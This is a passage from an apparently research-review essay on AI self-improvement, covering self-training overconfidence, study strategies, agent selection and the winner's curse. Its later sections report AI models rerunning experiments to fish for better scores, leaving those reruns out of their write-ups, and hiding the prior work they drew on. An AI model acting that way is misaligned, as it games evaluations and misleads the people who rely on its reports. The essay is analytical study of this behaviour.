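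Shared parameters can also spread improvement from one question to another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from other questions in the batch. Correct votes tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong votes push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

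Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When they reversed about 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 to the true update. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by that rule, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed partly the wrong way. A coding assistant might still improve if it misjudged a few unrelated solutions, but if it consistently overrated long ones, it would learn to write long solutions.

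The worked example is too pessimistic about early training. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 steps and examined 66 hard problems that it had not trained on and where its majority answer had been wrong. After training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. However, the majority-vote reward increasingly overstated the model's actual accuracy, with the gap growing from 9 to 15 points during the run, while in a matching run with true rewards it stayed at 9 or 10. On a wider set of test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true rewards.

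Developers have added safeguards to majority voting, such as ignoring uncertain votes or stepping in when correct answers begin to disappear. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Overconfidence without a reward

A model can become overconfident even when nobody rewards it for confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (*Temperature, Not Knowledge*, 2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

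Five rounds of self-training hardly changed the model's accuracy, which went from 57.3% to 56.7%, or its AUROC, which went from 0.711 to 0.704, but they did change its confidence. The original model's confidence already averaged 96%, so a further rise would barely have shown. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy before measuring the change. On that scale, the model was overconfident by 4.9 points after self-training. Its accuracy on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%. A system that kept only the changes it was surest of would rely on these judgements, and the nearly constant AUROC would not have revealed that they had become less reliable.

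*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drawback when self-training works. Training on successful reasoning raises accuracy but makes models overconfident and less able to represent uncertainty.

Self-training does not have to sharpen a model, however. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If it trains on a fair sample of its own answers, it sees A and B in those same proportions, and the two pulls balance. In general, for a model $p_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the average update is zero:

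$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The result concerns the average. Any one sample still moves the model, but in no consistent direction.

Sumit and colleagues identified two common practices that upset the balance. Their standard procedure trained on each answer twice, so the second pass pulled the model further towards an answer it had already moved towards. It also used top-p sampling, which keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability. If one token has at least 95% by itself, the model always picks it. This happened for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. As the model became more confident, it produced less varied training data, which made it more confident still.

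They then removed each practice and measured how much entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, the model kept from one round to the next:

| Procedure | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---:|
| Standard: two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, full sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes on half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, full sampling | 100.3% |

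The third row is a control with as many updates as a single pass over all the answers. It loses about twice as much entropy per round, so the amount of training alone cannot explain the benefit of a single pass. The results for the two procedures with full sampling come from one run each.

In another test, also a single run, the model trained only on the half of its answers it was most confident in. It ended up overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half barely changed its calibration. Like a majority-vote reward, filtering by confidence shifts training towards answers the model already favours.

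Remedies for overconfidence did not necessarily improve discrimination. Each row below changes one part of the standard procedure and averages three runs:

| Change | Overconfidence after five rounds | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +4.9 points | 0.704 |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 points | 0.727 |
| Entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty | 0.0 points | 0.715 |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model is sure of | −13.2 points | 0.742 |
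| Two fully sampled answers per question | −6.9 points | 0.742 |
| Reference answers for half the questions | −19.0 points | 0.720 |

Training for a single pass and adding the entropy bonus each kept the model close to calibrated, but neither reliably improved AUROC. Focal loss and training on two answers per question did improve AUROC, but made the model underconfident. Even mixing in reference answers, a standard defence against the decline of models trained on their own output, mainly lowered the model's confidence. These differences are all small and come from one small model.

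### When to recalibrate

Rescaling can correct a general rise in confidence, but a correction made before self-improvement may no longer fit afterwards. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared calibrating once before several rounds of self-improvement, once after them, and in every round. The paper is inconsistent about which schedule worked best. According to the abstract, it was calibrating in every round, but the introduction, results and conclusion all say it was calibrating once at the end. The results section reports that this gave a markedly lower calibration error than the other two schedules, but the results appear only in charts, without a table of figures that might settle the matter. The results section is the better guide to what the experiment found because it is more detailed, but the contradiction makes the paper weak evidence for any schedule.

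The experiment also involved no training between rounds. Two models, Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, answered MMLU questions, criticised their own answers and revised them. Huang and colleagues report that calibration worsened over the rounds and that the models' high-confidence answers became less accurate. They suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence and so undoes earlier calibration. That could explain why calibrating first did poorly, but not why calibrating in every round did worse than calibrating at the end, since both schedules finish with a calibration step.

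Sumit and colleagues, who did retrain their model, had more success with a new correction in each round. They set the confidence temperature so that the model's average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated original. This method requires correct answers only once, at the start. In all but one of the procedures they tested, its calibration error was within 0.01 of the error they could achieve using correct answers every time. Combining the method with focal loss gave both a low calibration error and better discrimination than standard self-training.

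The method worked because the model's accuracy had barely changed, so its original level of uncertainty was still appropriate. Restoring that uncertainty would have made the model underconfident if self-training had raised accuracy by 20 points, and would have left it overconfident if accuracy had fallen. A self-improving system could determine whether its confidence should have risen only by testing itself on questions with known answers to see whether it had improved.

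## Do learners and AI systems choose good ways to improve?

Even a learner who judged their own abilities perfectly would have to decide what to practise, which method to use and when to stop. An AI system that directs its own improvement has to make the same decisions. If it has kept several versions of itself, it must also decide which one to build on.

### How students study

Kornell and Bjork (2007) surveyed 472 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 76% said they reread whole chapters or the parts they had underlined. Around 90% also tested themselves in some way, but few did so because it helps them remember. According to Bjork and colleagues' review of the survey, about 70% used self-testing to find out how well they knew the material, and only 18% used it because they learned more from it than from rereading. McCabe (2010) found that most students consider rereading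 better than self-testing.

Students' answers about how they study depend on how researchers ask. When students at Washington University described their study strategies in their own words, only 11% mentioned practising recall. About 42% of the same students chose self-testing when it was listed as an option. Bjork and colleagues suggest that students think of a test as a measurement, so they don't think to list it as a way of learning.

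Surveys are poor evidence on whether these choices matter. Among 324 students at Kent State University, both self-testing and rereading were correlated with grades, perhaps because good students do more of everything. A meta-analysis of 67 samples, with more than 19,000 students, found that general strategies such as outlining or repeating material correlated only weakly with grades. Experiments that assign students a study method, like Roediger and Karpicke's, provide better evidence.

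Tauber and colleagues (2012) gave students 30 minutes to learn to recognise families of birds and let them choose which family each new bird came from. Three quarters preferred to stay with one family, typically viewing about five of its six birds before moving on. They would probably have learned better by mixing the families, because mixing the works of different painters helped people learn to recognise the painters.

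Students do make some good choices. After a practice test, they restudy almost exclusively the items they missed. They tend to choose taking a test on a list over restudying it, especially if the test comes with feedback. Many flashcard users report that they continue until they have recalled an answer at least three times, which leads to much better retention than stopping after one success. But they mostly use the cards in the last day or two before an exam, so they lose the benefit of spacing out their study.

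Students may study poorly partly because nobody has shown them a better way. In two surveys, between 65% and 80% said that being taught was not the reason they studied the way they did.

### The hardest items or the nearest ones

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people divide their study time. In the discrepancy-reduction account, learners compare each item with a target level of mastery and work longest on the items that fall furthest short. In the other, they work in what Metcalfe calls the region of proximal learning, starting with the easiest items they have not yet learned.

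Each account describes what people do in some conditions. Students who pace their own study usually spend longer on difficult items, as the first account predicts. But when Thiede and Dunlosky (1999) asked students to learn only 6 of 30 items, the students restudied a few of the easiest. Other experiments found that people sometimes study easy items first and for longer, and that this can improve learning.

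Whether a learner should focus on easy or hard items depends on the time available. Suppose a student has ten minutes before a test and six words left to learn. Five would take two minutes each, and the sixth would take ten. Starting with the easy words adds five correct answers, while starting with the hard one adds one. With an hour, the student can learn all six and should spend the most time on the hard word. To choose well, the student therefore has to estimate how much each item would gain from more study, as well as how well they know it now.

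People do not always deliberately choose what to study. Native English speakers shown an array of items tend to study them from left to right or top to bottom, regardless of difficulty.

### Stopping too early

Students who can drop items from a study list tend to drop each one as soon as they believe they have learned it, even though trying to recall it again would strengthen the memory. Students who reach that belief earlier therefore get less practice.

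In *Overconfidence Produces Underachievement* (Dunlosky and Rawson, 2012), students learned definitions of technical terms by typing each one from memory and judging how much of their answer was right. A definition stayed in the list until the student had judged it correct three times, so students who marked their own answers too generously stopped too soon. In a test two days later, students who had judged their answers more accurately remembered more. One of the two studies manipulated the accuracy of the judgements, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between overconfidence and poor results. Accurate judgements helped these students decide when to stop studying, whereas in the experiment by Thiede and colleagues they had helped students choose what to reread.

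Kornell and Bjork (2009) asked people to study word pairs once and predict their recall after up to three more study sessions. The participants overestimated what they already knew and underestimated how much they would gain from further study. Bjork and colleagues point out that both errors give people reason to study less than they should.

Some researchers have proposed that people stop studying when they feel they are no longer making progress, rather than when they reach a fixed standard. That rule would be sensible if the feeling were accurate, and it would keep people from spending an evening on something they cannot yet learn.

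### Learning progress as a rule for choosing practice

AI researchers have turned the same idea into a rule for choosing what a system should practise. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) used it in a robot that preferred activities in which its predictions were improving fastest. If $s_i(t)$ is the system's score on skill $i$ after round $t$, its learning progress on that skill is:

$$\mathrm{LP}_i(t) = s_i(t) - s_i(t-1)$$

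The system practises the skill with the highest value. Suppose the coding assistant has spent equal effort on three skills:

| Skill | Previous score | Current score | Learning progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs within one file | 88% | 89% | +1 point |
| Repairs across several files | 41% | 49% | +8 points |
| Repairs in a rare language | 6% | 6% | 0 points |

A system that chose tasks by learning progress would work on repairs across several files. If it chose the task with the highest current score instead, it would work on repairs within one file, where there is little left to gain. If it chose the one with the lowest, it would work on the rare language, where practice has achieved nothing so far.

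The rule assumes that recent progress will continue, which may be wrong just before a breakthrough or a plateau. It also needs precise scores, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another combines their errors. If each score for repairs across several files came from 50 separate tasks, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 10 points, larger than the apparent gain. With 2,000 tasks per score, it would be under 2 points.

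Suppose an assistant measures its progress by subtracting an earlier self-assessed score from a later one. If it always overrates itself by 20 points, the error cancels out. But if its overconfidence is growing, the difference overstates its progress. A model that trains on its own majority votes would then appear to be learning fastest wherever it was becoming most certain, including on questions it was getting wrong.

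Some language models now write their own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposed short programming problems and tried to solve them, and a program checked its answers by running the code. The model received no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solved. For any other problem, the reward was one minus the model's success rate, so a problem it solved a quarter of the time had a reward of 0.75. This reward depends on the current success rate, not on whether practising the problem helps, so it is closer to Metcalfe's region of proximal learning than to learning progress. The model got better at mathematics and programming without any problems written by people. However, its results were only slightly worse when the researchers stopped training it to propose better problems, which suggests that choosing problems well contributed little to the improvement.

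*R-Zero* (2025) removed the outside check as well. One copy of a model was rewarded for writing questions on which another copy's answers agreed about half the time, and the second copy was trained on its own majority answers. Both copies improved for a while. But as the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of correct majority answers fell from about four in five to under two thirds. The questions at the edge of a model's ability are also the ones on which its majority vote is least reliable.

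### Which version should be the parent?

A self-improving system often keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round it selects one as the parent, modifies it to produce a child, and tests the child. The highest-scoring version is the obvious choice of parent but may not be the best one, because the score measures how well a version does its tasks, which can differ from how well it produces better successors.

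*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains when getting better at a task should also make a system better at improving itself. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, consisted of coding agents that rewrote their own code, so an agent that became better at coding could also become better at rewriting itself. Becoming better at writing poetry would not necessarily help an agent do that. Zhang and colleagues built a system that combined a part that performs the task with a part that makes modifications, and let it edit both. When they moved evolved agents to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications.

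The rule for choosing parents favours versions with high scores but makes a version less likely to be chosen if it already has many children. This spreads the search over different lines of descent. Without this open-ended exploration, the system made little or no progress. In the main experiments, however, the researchers wrote the selection rule and the system could not change it, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose parents well.

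*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that a coding agent's own score was an unreliable guide to how well its descendants would do. It proposed judging each agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A solves 60% of its tasks and its three descendants solve 52%, 55% and 58%. Agent B solves 50%, but its descendants solve 57%, 61% and 66%. If every agent attempts the same number of tasks, A's group averages 56.3% and B's 58.5%. A search that used only the two original scores would build on A, while this method would favour B's line.

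The difference resembles the one between performance during practice and lasting learning, because in both cases an immediate result is used in place of a later one. But the family average is of little use for a new version, which has no descendants. The system must spend money expanding that version before it can learn much about its promise.

### Sixteen evolved agents

The most detailed evidence on these choices comes from *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran four published methods for improving an agent's harness: AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA. Running each method from two starting harnesses on two sets of tasks produced 16 evolved agents, all using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One harness, MiniSWE, allowed changes to its inner code, while the other, Codex, allowed changes only to outer layers such as prompts, skills and settings. The tasks were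 97 banking requests, such as disputing a charge or opening an account, and 89 coding tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.

Every agent attempted every task eight times. Wang and colleagues distinguish reliability, the share of all attempts that succeed, from coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once. Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 agents and coverage in 10. But all 16 gained some tasks that the original agent had never solved and lost some that it had. These four agents show how much the averages can hide:

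| Method and harness | Tasks | Original reliability | Evolved reliability | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AHE, MiniSWE | Banking | 27.4% | 32.9% | 15 | 4 |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | Banking | 27.4% | 32.6% | 13 | 10 |
| A-Evolve, Codex | Banking | 30.3% | 28.1% | 9 | 8 |
| HyperAgents, Codex | Coding | 69.9% | 72.6% | 2 | 5 |

The first two agents have almost the same reliability, but the second lost more than twice as many tasks. A system that used only the average to choose a parent would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

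Some of this turnover is due to chance. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. An unchanged agent that made two sets of eight attempts would therefore solve such a task in one set but not the other almost half the time. When Wang and colleagues compared the first four attempts with the last four, some of the overall trends on the banking tasks changed direction. An unchanged agent might also have both gained and lost tasks, which makes it less remarkable that all 16 agents did.

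The largest changes are harder to attribute to luck. The original Codex agent failed a database recovery task in all eight attempts because it destroyed a log file while inspecting it. The version evolved with GEPA copied the file first and succeeded seven times. But the version evolved with AHE never completed a banking request that the original agent had completed in five of eight attempts. In the attempt the researchers examined, it opened a checking account but stopped before handling the customer's savings and funding requests.

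### Did the best scorers make the best parents?

Wang and colleagues then tested how well current scores predict further improvement. For each combination of harness and task set, they treated the four evolved agents as possible parents and used the same analysis and modification process to produce three children from each. They compared the children's average reliability with the parent's on tasks not used in the search, and defined the best parent as the one whose children improved on it most on average.

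The highest-scoring parent was the best in none of the four pools. The researchers also worked out how often existing selection rules, drawn from three of the methods, would have picked the best parent:

| Tasks | Harness | Existing rules | Random choice | Average change from the best parent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | 25% | −2.0 points |
| Banking | Codex | 8.8% | 25% | +19.6 points |
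| Coding | MiniSWE | 59.5% | 25% | +4.0 points |
| Coding | Codex | 55.7% | 25% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on banking tasks and much better than chance on coding. The rules used results from the search, while the researchers identified the top scorer from the separate test, so the rules could beat chance on coding even though the top scorer was never the best parent. In the first pool, even the best parent's children were worse than their parent on average.

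Four pools are too few to show that high scorers make poor parents. If the top scorer had the same one-in-four chance of being the best parent as any other, it would fail to be the best in all four pools about 32% of the time. The measure is also biased against top scorers because it subtracts the parent's own score. Suppose two parents both have a true success rate of 37%, but by luck one scores 40% and the other 34%. If the children of both average 37%, the first parent's children appear three points worse than their parent, and the second's appear three points better. Testing each parent again and using the new score only for the subtraction would remove this bias.

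A developer doesn't always want the largest improvement, either. A parent that scores 70% and whose children gain two points leads to a better agent today (72%) than one that scores 60% and whose children gain eight (68%). The second may be the better choice if many rounds remain and its descendants keep improving. Wang and colleagues measured only one round.

Their experiment is also narrower in scope than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The same outside process modified every parent, so the results show how easily that process could improve each agent, not how well the agent could improve itself. For the same reason, a link between coding skill and self-modification cannot explain why the selection rules did better on coding tasks.

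### Combining, keeping and stopping

Wang and colleagues isolated two groups of changes from each of eight evolved agents and added each group alone to the original agent. They compared these changes with generic reminders, such as to check tools and verify results. The specific changes led to higher reliability than the reminders in 15 of 16 cases. With the Codex harness, the reminders lowered reliability on both sets of tasks. A coding assistant that responded to every failure by telling itself to be more careful would probably gain little.

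Changes that help individually can interfere with each other. In the HyperAgents version of MiniSWE, one group of changes raised reliability on banking tasks from 27.4% to 34.4%, and another raised it to 32.0%. The complete agent reached only 32.6%, so it might have done better without the second group. Changes can also help only in combination. With HyperAgents and Codex on coding tasks, one group alone lowered reliability from 69.9% to 69.1% and another lowered it to 68.0%, but the complete agent reached 72.6%. A system that tested each group separately and kept only those that helped would have rejected both.

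Strict rules for keeping changes have a similar weakness. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues applied two kinds of rule to four versions from each of the 16 runs. The methods' own rules kept the best version in 15 runs, but in 13 of those they kept all four versions and left the choice for later. A stricter rule, which required a higher average and limited losses on individual tasks to an average of five points, kept the best version in only six runs.

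The stricter rule also relied on little evidence, only two attempts at each of about 20 tasks. If every task had an even chance of success, an exact copy of the current agent would appear to lose an average of 19 points per task before counting any gains, nearly four times the limit. The problem is smaller in practice because many real tasks are easier or harder than that. But a rule meant to protect existing abilities can still reject good changes because of chance.

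One run shows how hard it is to know when to stop. AHE ran for 20 rounds on the banking tasks with MiniSWE, at a cost of $1,235, and selected the version from round 2. A version from round 9 did better on the 27 tasks kept out of the search. AHE would not have produced that version if it had stopped when its own scores stopped rising, but it did not select it after continuing either.

Better decisions may help. Wang and colleagues revised A-Evolve so that it broke ties between parents in favour of the one with fewer lost tasks, based its changes on specific behaviour, and accepted a new version with an equal score if it was cheaper to run. The revised method had the highest reliability of the five methods in all four settings. However, it changed several decisions at once and ran only once in each setting, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from choosing better parents.

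### Misjudgement or missing skill?

A system can choose badly because it misjudges its situation or because it lacks the skill to do better. The coding assistant might keep a weak checklist because it rates the checklist as effective, or because it can't produce an alternative, even though it rates the checklist as weak. Accurate feedback would correct the choice in the first case but add nothing in the second, where the assessment is already right. One way to tell the two causes apart is to give the system the correct assessment and see whether its choice improves.

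Students sometimes choose badly because they misjudge their own knowledge, and sometimes because they do not know of a better method. The students who stopped studying too early in Dunlosky and Rawson's experiment had misjudged their answers. Someone who has never heard of spacing may judge their own knowledge correctly and still cram.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They may have reused ideas because they lacked better ones. Relying on first attempts looks more like misjudgement,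 particularly since the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. But they might also have stopped there because they didn't know how to improve the attempt, or because their training rewarded finishing quickly. Epoch's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

In Epoch's previous round of tests, a mistake in experimental design led to a misjudgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If it had been directing its own improvement, it might have set out to fix a weakness that did not exist.

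Models can be good at carrying out research but poor at choosing what to research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to invent a training method that would match one researchers had recently published, which the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The low score could have come from weak ideas, poor choices between ideas or faulty experiments.

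Agents do better when the goal is clear and a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train faults such as deception out of another model. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, ran short training experiments and used safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results, so they were probably not limited by a shortage of good starting ideas. The agents chose their own methods, but people had chosen the faults to work on, and the agents did not have to judge their own success because the benchmarks measured it.

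## Why do self-reported gains exceed real ones?

Even when a system measures its progress with a benchmark instead of its own judgment, it may overstate its gains. Every test score contains some luck, so a system that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to select for luck as well as quality. That change's score therefore tends to overstate its value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even when the scoring is unbiased and the system reports its results honestly.

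### The luckiest of twenty changes

Let $\theta_i$ be the true gain from change $i$, and let $x_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$ be the measured gain. The error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero, so each measurement is unbiased. If $w$ is the change with the highest measured gain, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_w] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i x_i\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[x_i] = \max_i \theta_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\theta_w]$$

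Suppose a system tests a batch of changes and keeps the one with the highest score, and each change's score equals its true gain on average. The highest score is never below the score of the change with the largest true gain, so on average it is at least as high as that largest gain. The true gain of the change the system keeps cannot exceed that largest gain. On average, then, the kept change's measured gain is at least as large as its true gain, and it is larger whenever luck can affect which change scores highest.

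Suppose the coding assistant tries 20 changes to its harness, none of which has any effect, and measures each gain with a standard error of 2 points. A test of 625 tasks has about that precision for an assistant that solves half of them, if its developers already know its original success rate. With independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's apparent gain averages $\sigma m_n$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard error, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 changes $m_n$ is 1.87, so the winner appears 3.7 points better although it does nothing:

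| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the winner |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

An ordinary significance test does not solve the problem. A useless change has a 5% chance of appearing at least 3.3 points better, which is enough to pass the usual one-sided test. If a system tries 20 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

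### Adding up five rounds

The total error over several rounds depends on how the assistant keeps its accounts. Say it runs five rounds of 20 useless changes and builds on the winner each time. It could measure every change against the current version and add up the five winning gains. Or it could keep the best score on record and replace it only when a later change scores higher:

| Round | Sum of winning gains | Best score so far, minus the original | True gain |
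|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 0 |

With the first method, an assistant that started with a 50% success rate would report almost 69% after five rounds while still solving half its tasks. The second method produces a smaller error because each lucky score is harder for later scores to beat.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a loop in which the false gain depends on the number of candidates scored rather than the number of rounds, and calculates how many useless changes the loop would accept. The $i$-th score has a one in $i$ chance of being the highest so far, so a loop that starts with the original system and tries 99 useless changes accepts 4.2 of them on average, and records each as an improvement with a higher score than the last.

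Real loops can do better or worse than this. Chen and colleagues assume that the errors are independent, but versions that attempt the same tasks have partly correlated errors. If the tasks happen to be easy, every version scores well and none gains an advantage. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept no useless changes.

Testing the winner again on new tasks removes the overstatement. The second score has its own error, but that error averages zero because it had no influence on the choice. In the example, the expected gain on the retest is zero, with the same standard error of 2 points. When each round tests 20 changes, one retest adds only 5% to the amount of testing. Comparing the final version with the original once gives a more precise measure of the total gain than adding up the gains from five retests, which has a standard error of 4.5 points. The correction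 holds only while the process doesn't use the new tasks to choose between versions.

Retesting removes luck, but not errors that the judge repeats. A judge that overrates long solutions will overrate them on new tasks too. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn.

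### When some of the changes work

Usually some changes do help, and the best score is then partly luck and partly merit. A shrinkage formula estimates how much is merit. If true gains follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and measurement errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true gain of a change with measured gain $x$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

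The fraction is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between changes. When that share is small, the formula pulls the estimate most of the way back to the average. These are the results for the best of 20 changes when the average true gain is zero and the measurement error is 2 points:

| Spread of true gains ($\tau$) | Winner's measured gain | Winner's expected true gain |
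|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 point | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 points | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 8.4 | 6.7 |

Choosing the best score is therefore worthwhile when the changes differ in value. The mistake is to report the winning score as the gain.

Shrinkage can also change the decision. If the true effects of changes have a mean of −1 point and a spread of 1 point, most changes do slight harm. A change that measures 3 points better with a standard error of 2 then has an expected true gain of −0.2 points, and the assistant should reject it. Shrinkage can also reverse the ranking of two changes. If true effects have a mean of zero and a spread of 2 points, a change that measures 6 points better with a standard error of 4 has an expected true gain of 1.2 points, while one that measures 4 points better with a standard error of 1 has an expected true gain of 3.2 points.

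To use the formula, the assistant needs to know how much true gains vary. It can estimate this by subtracting $\sigma^2$ from the variance of the measured gains, though 20 changes give only a rough estimate. It also has to include the failed changes, because the average change would look far too good if it counted only the successful ones.

Repeating each measurement reduces the error. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, AI models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier, and the researchers scored each solution by running it 200 times. Averaging 200 runs would cut an error of 2 points per run to 0.14, and the best of 20 useless changes would then appear only 0.3 points better. Repeating runs this many times is practical when each run is short, but much less so when each run trains a large model.

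### Repeating an experiment until it looks better

The winner's curse can also inflate the results of a single method. Training runs differ by chance, so a researcher who repeats a run several times and reports the best result will overstate what the method achieves. Owen and Bye found AI models doing this in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match a human invention they had not seen.

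The hidden invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new way of training a language model further and beat a strong existing baseline. The models had to come up with ideas, implement and test them, analyse the results, and decide when to stop.

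On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

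Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a good score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Readers need to know the number of attempts to correct for the winner's curse. In the earlier example, an apparent gain of 3.7 points would be fairly good evidence of improvement if it came from a single attempt, but it is what one would expect from the best of 20 useless attempts.

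The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little and barely mentioned existing work, even though the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on it. No individual statement was directly untrue, but a reader would not have learned that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Measuring performance again would reveal an inflated score, but only someone who knew the earlier research could detect a false impression of novelty.

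Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its account did not mention SDPO, even though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several poor results, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. None of the models matched the original result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so finding the idea was not the only obstacle.

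### Why this is not simple miscalibration

In the InnovationEval transcripts, both Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway, which does not fit an honest misjudgement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

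Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 did not simply misunderstand noise. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete to reduce the steps needed to train a small language model, also without internet access. The models differed sharply in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, although no run produced a fundamentally new method.

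But the transcripts do not establish a deliberate lie either. A model can recognise that a score is too high without being able to estimate the true gain accurately. It may also have misunderstood which practices the task allowed. In a project that runs for thousands of GPU-hours, a doubt in the model's reasoning may not affect a report it writes much later. Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

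Teaching the two models about the winner's curse would probably not help, because they had already identified the problem. A shrinkage formula would not help much either if the models left reruns out of the calculation. Developers can instead count the runs from the computer's logs and retest the final method themselves.

### Papers the original authors rejected

Agents can also overrate their work without hiding anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

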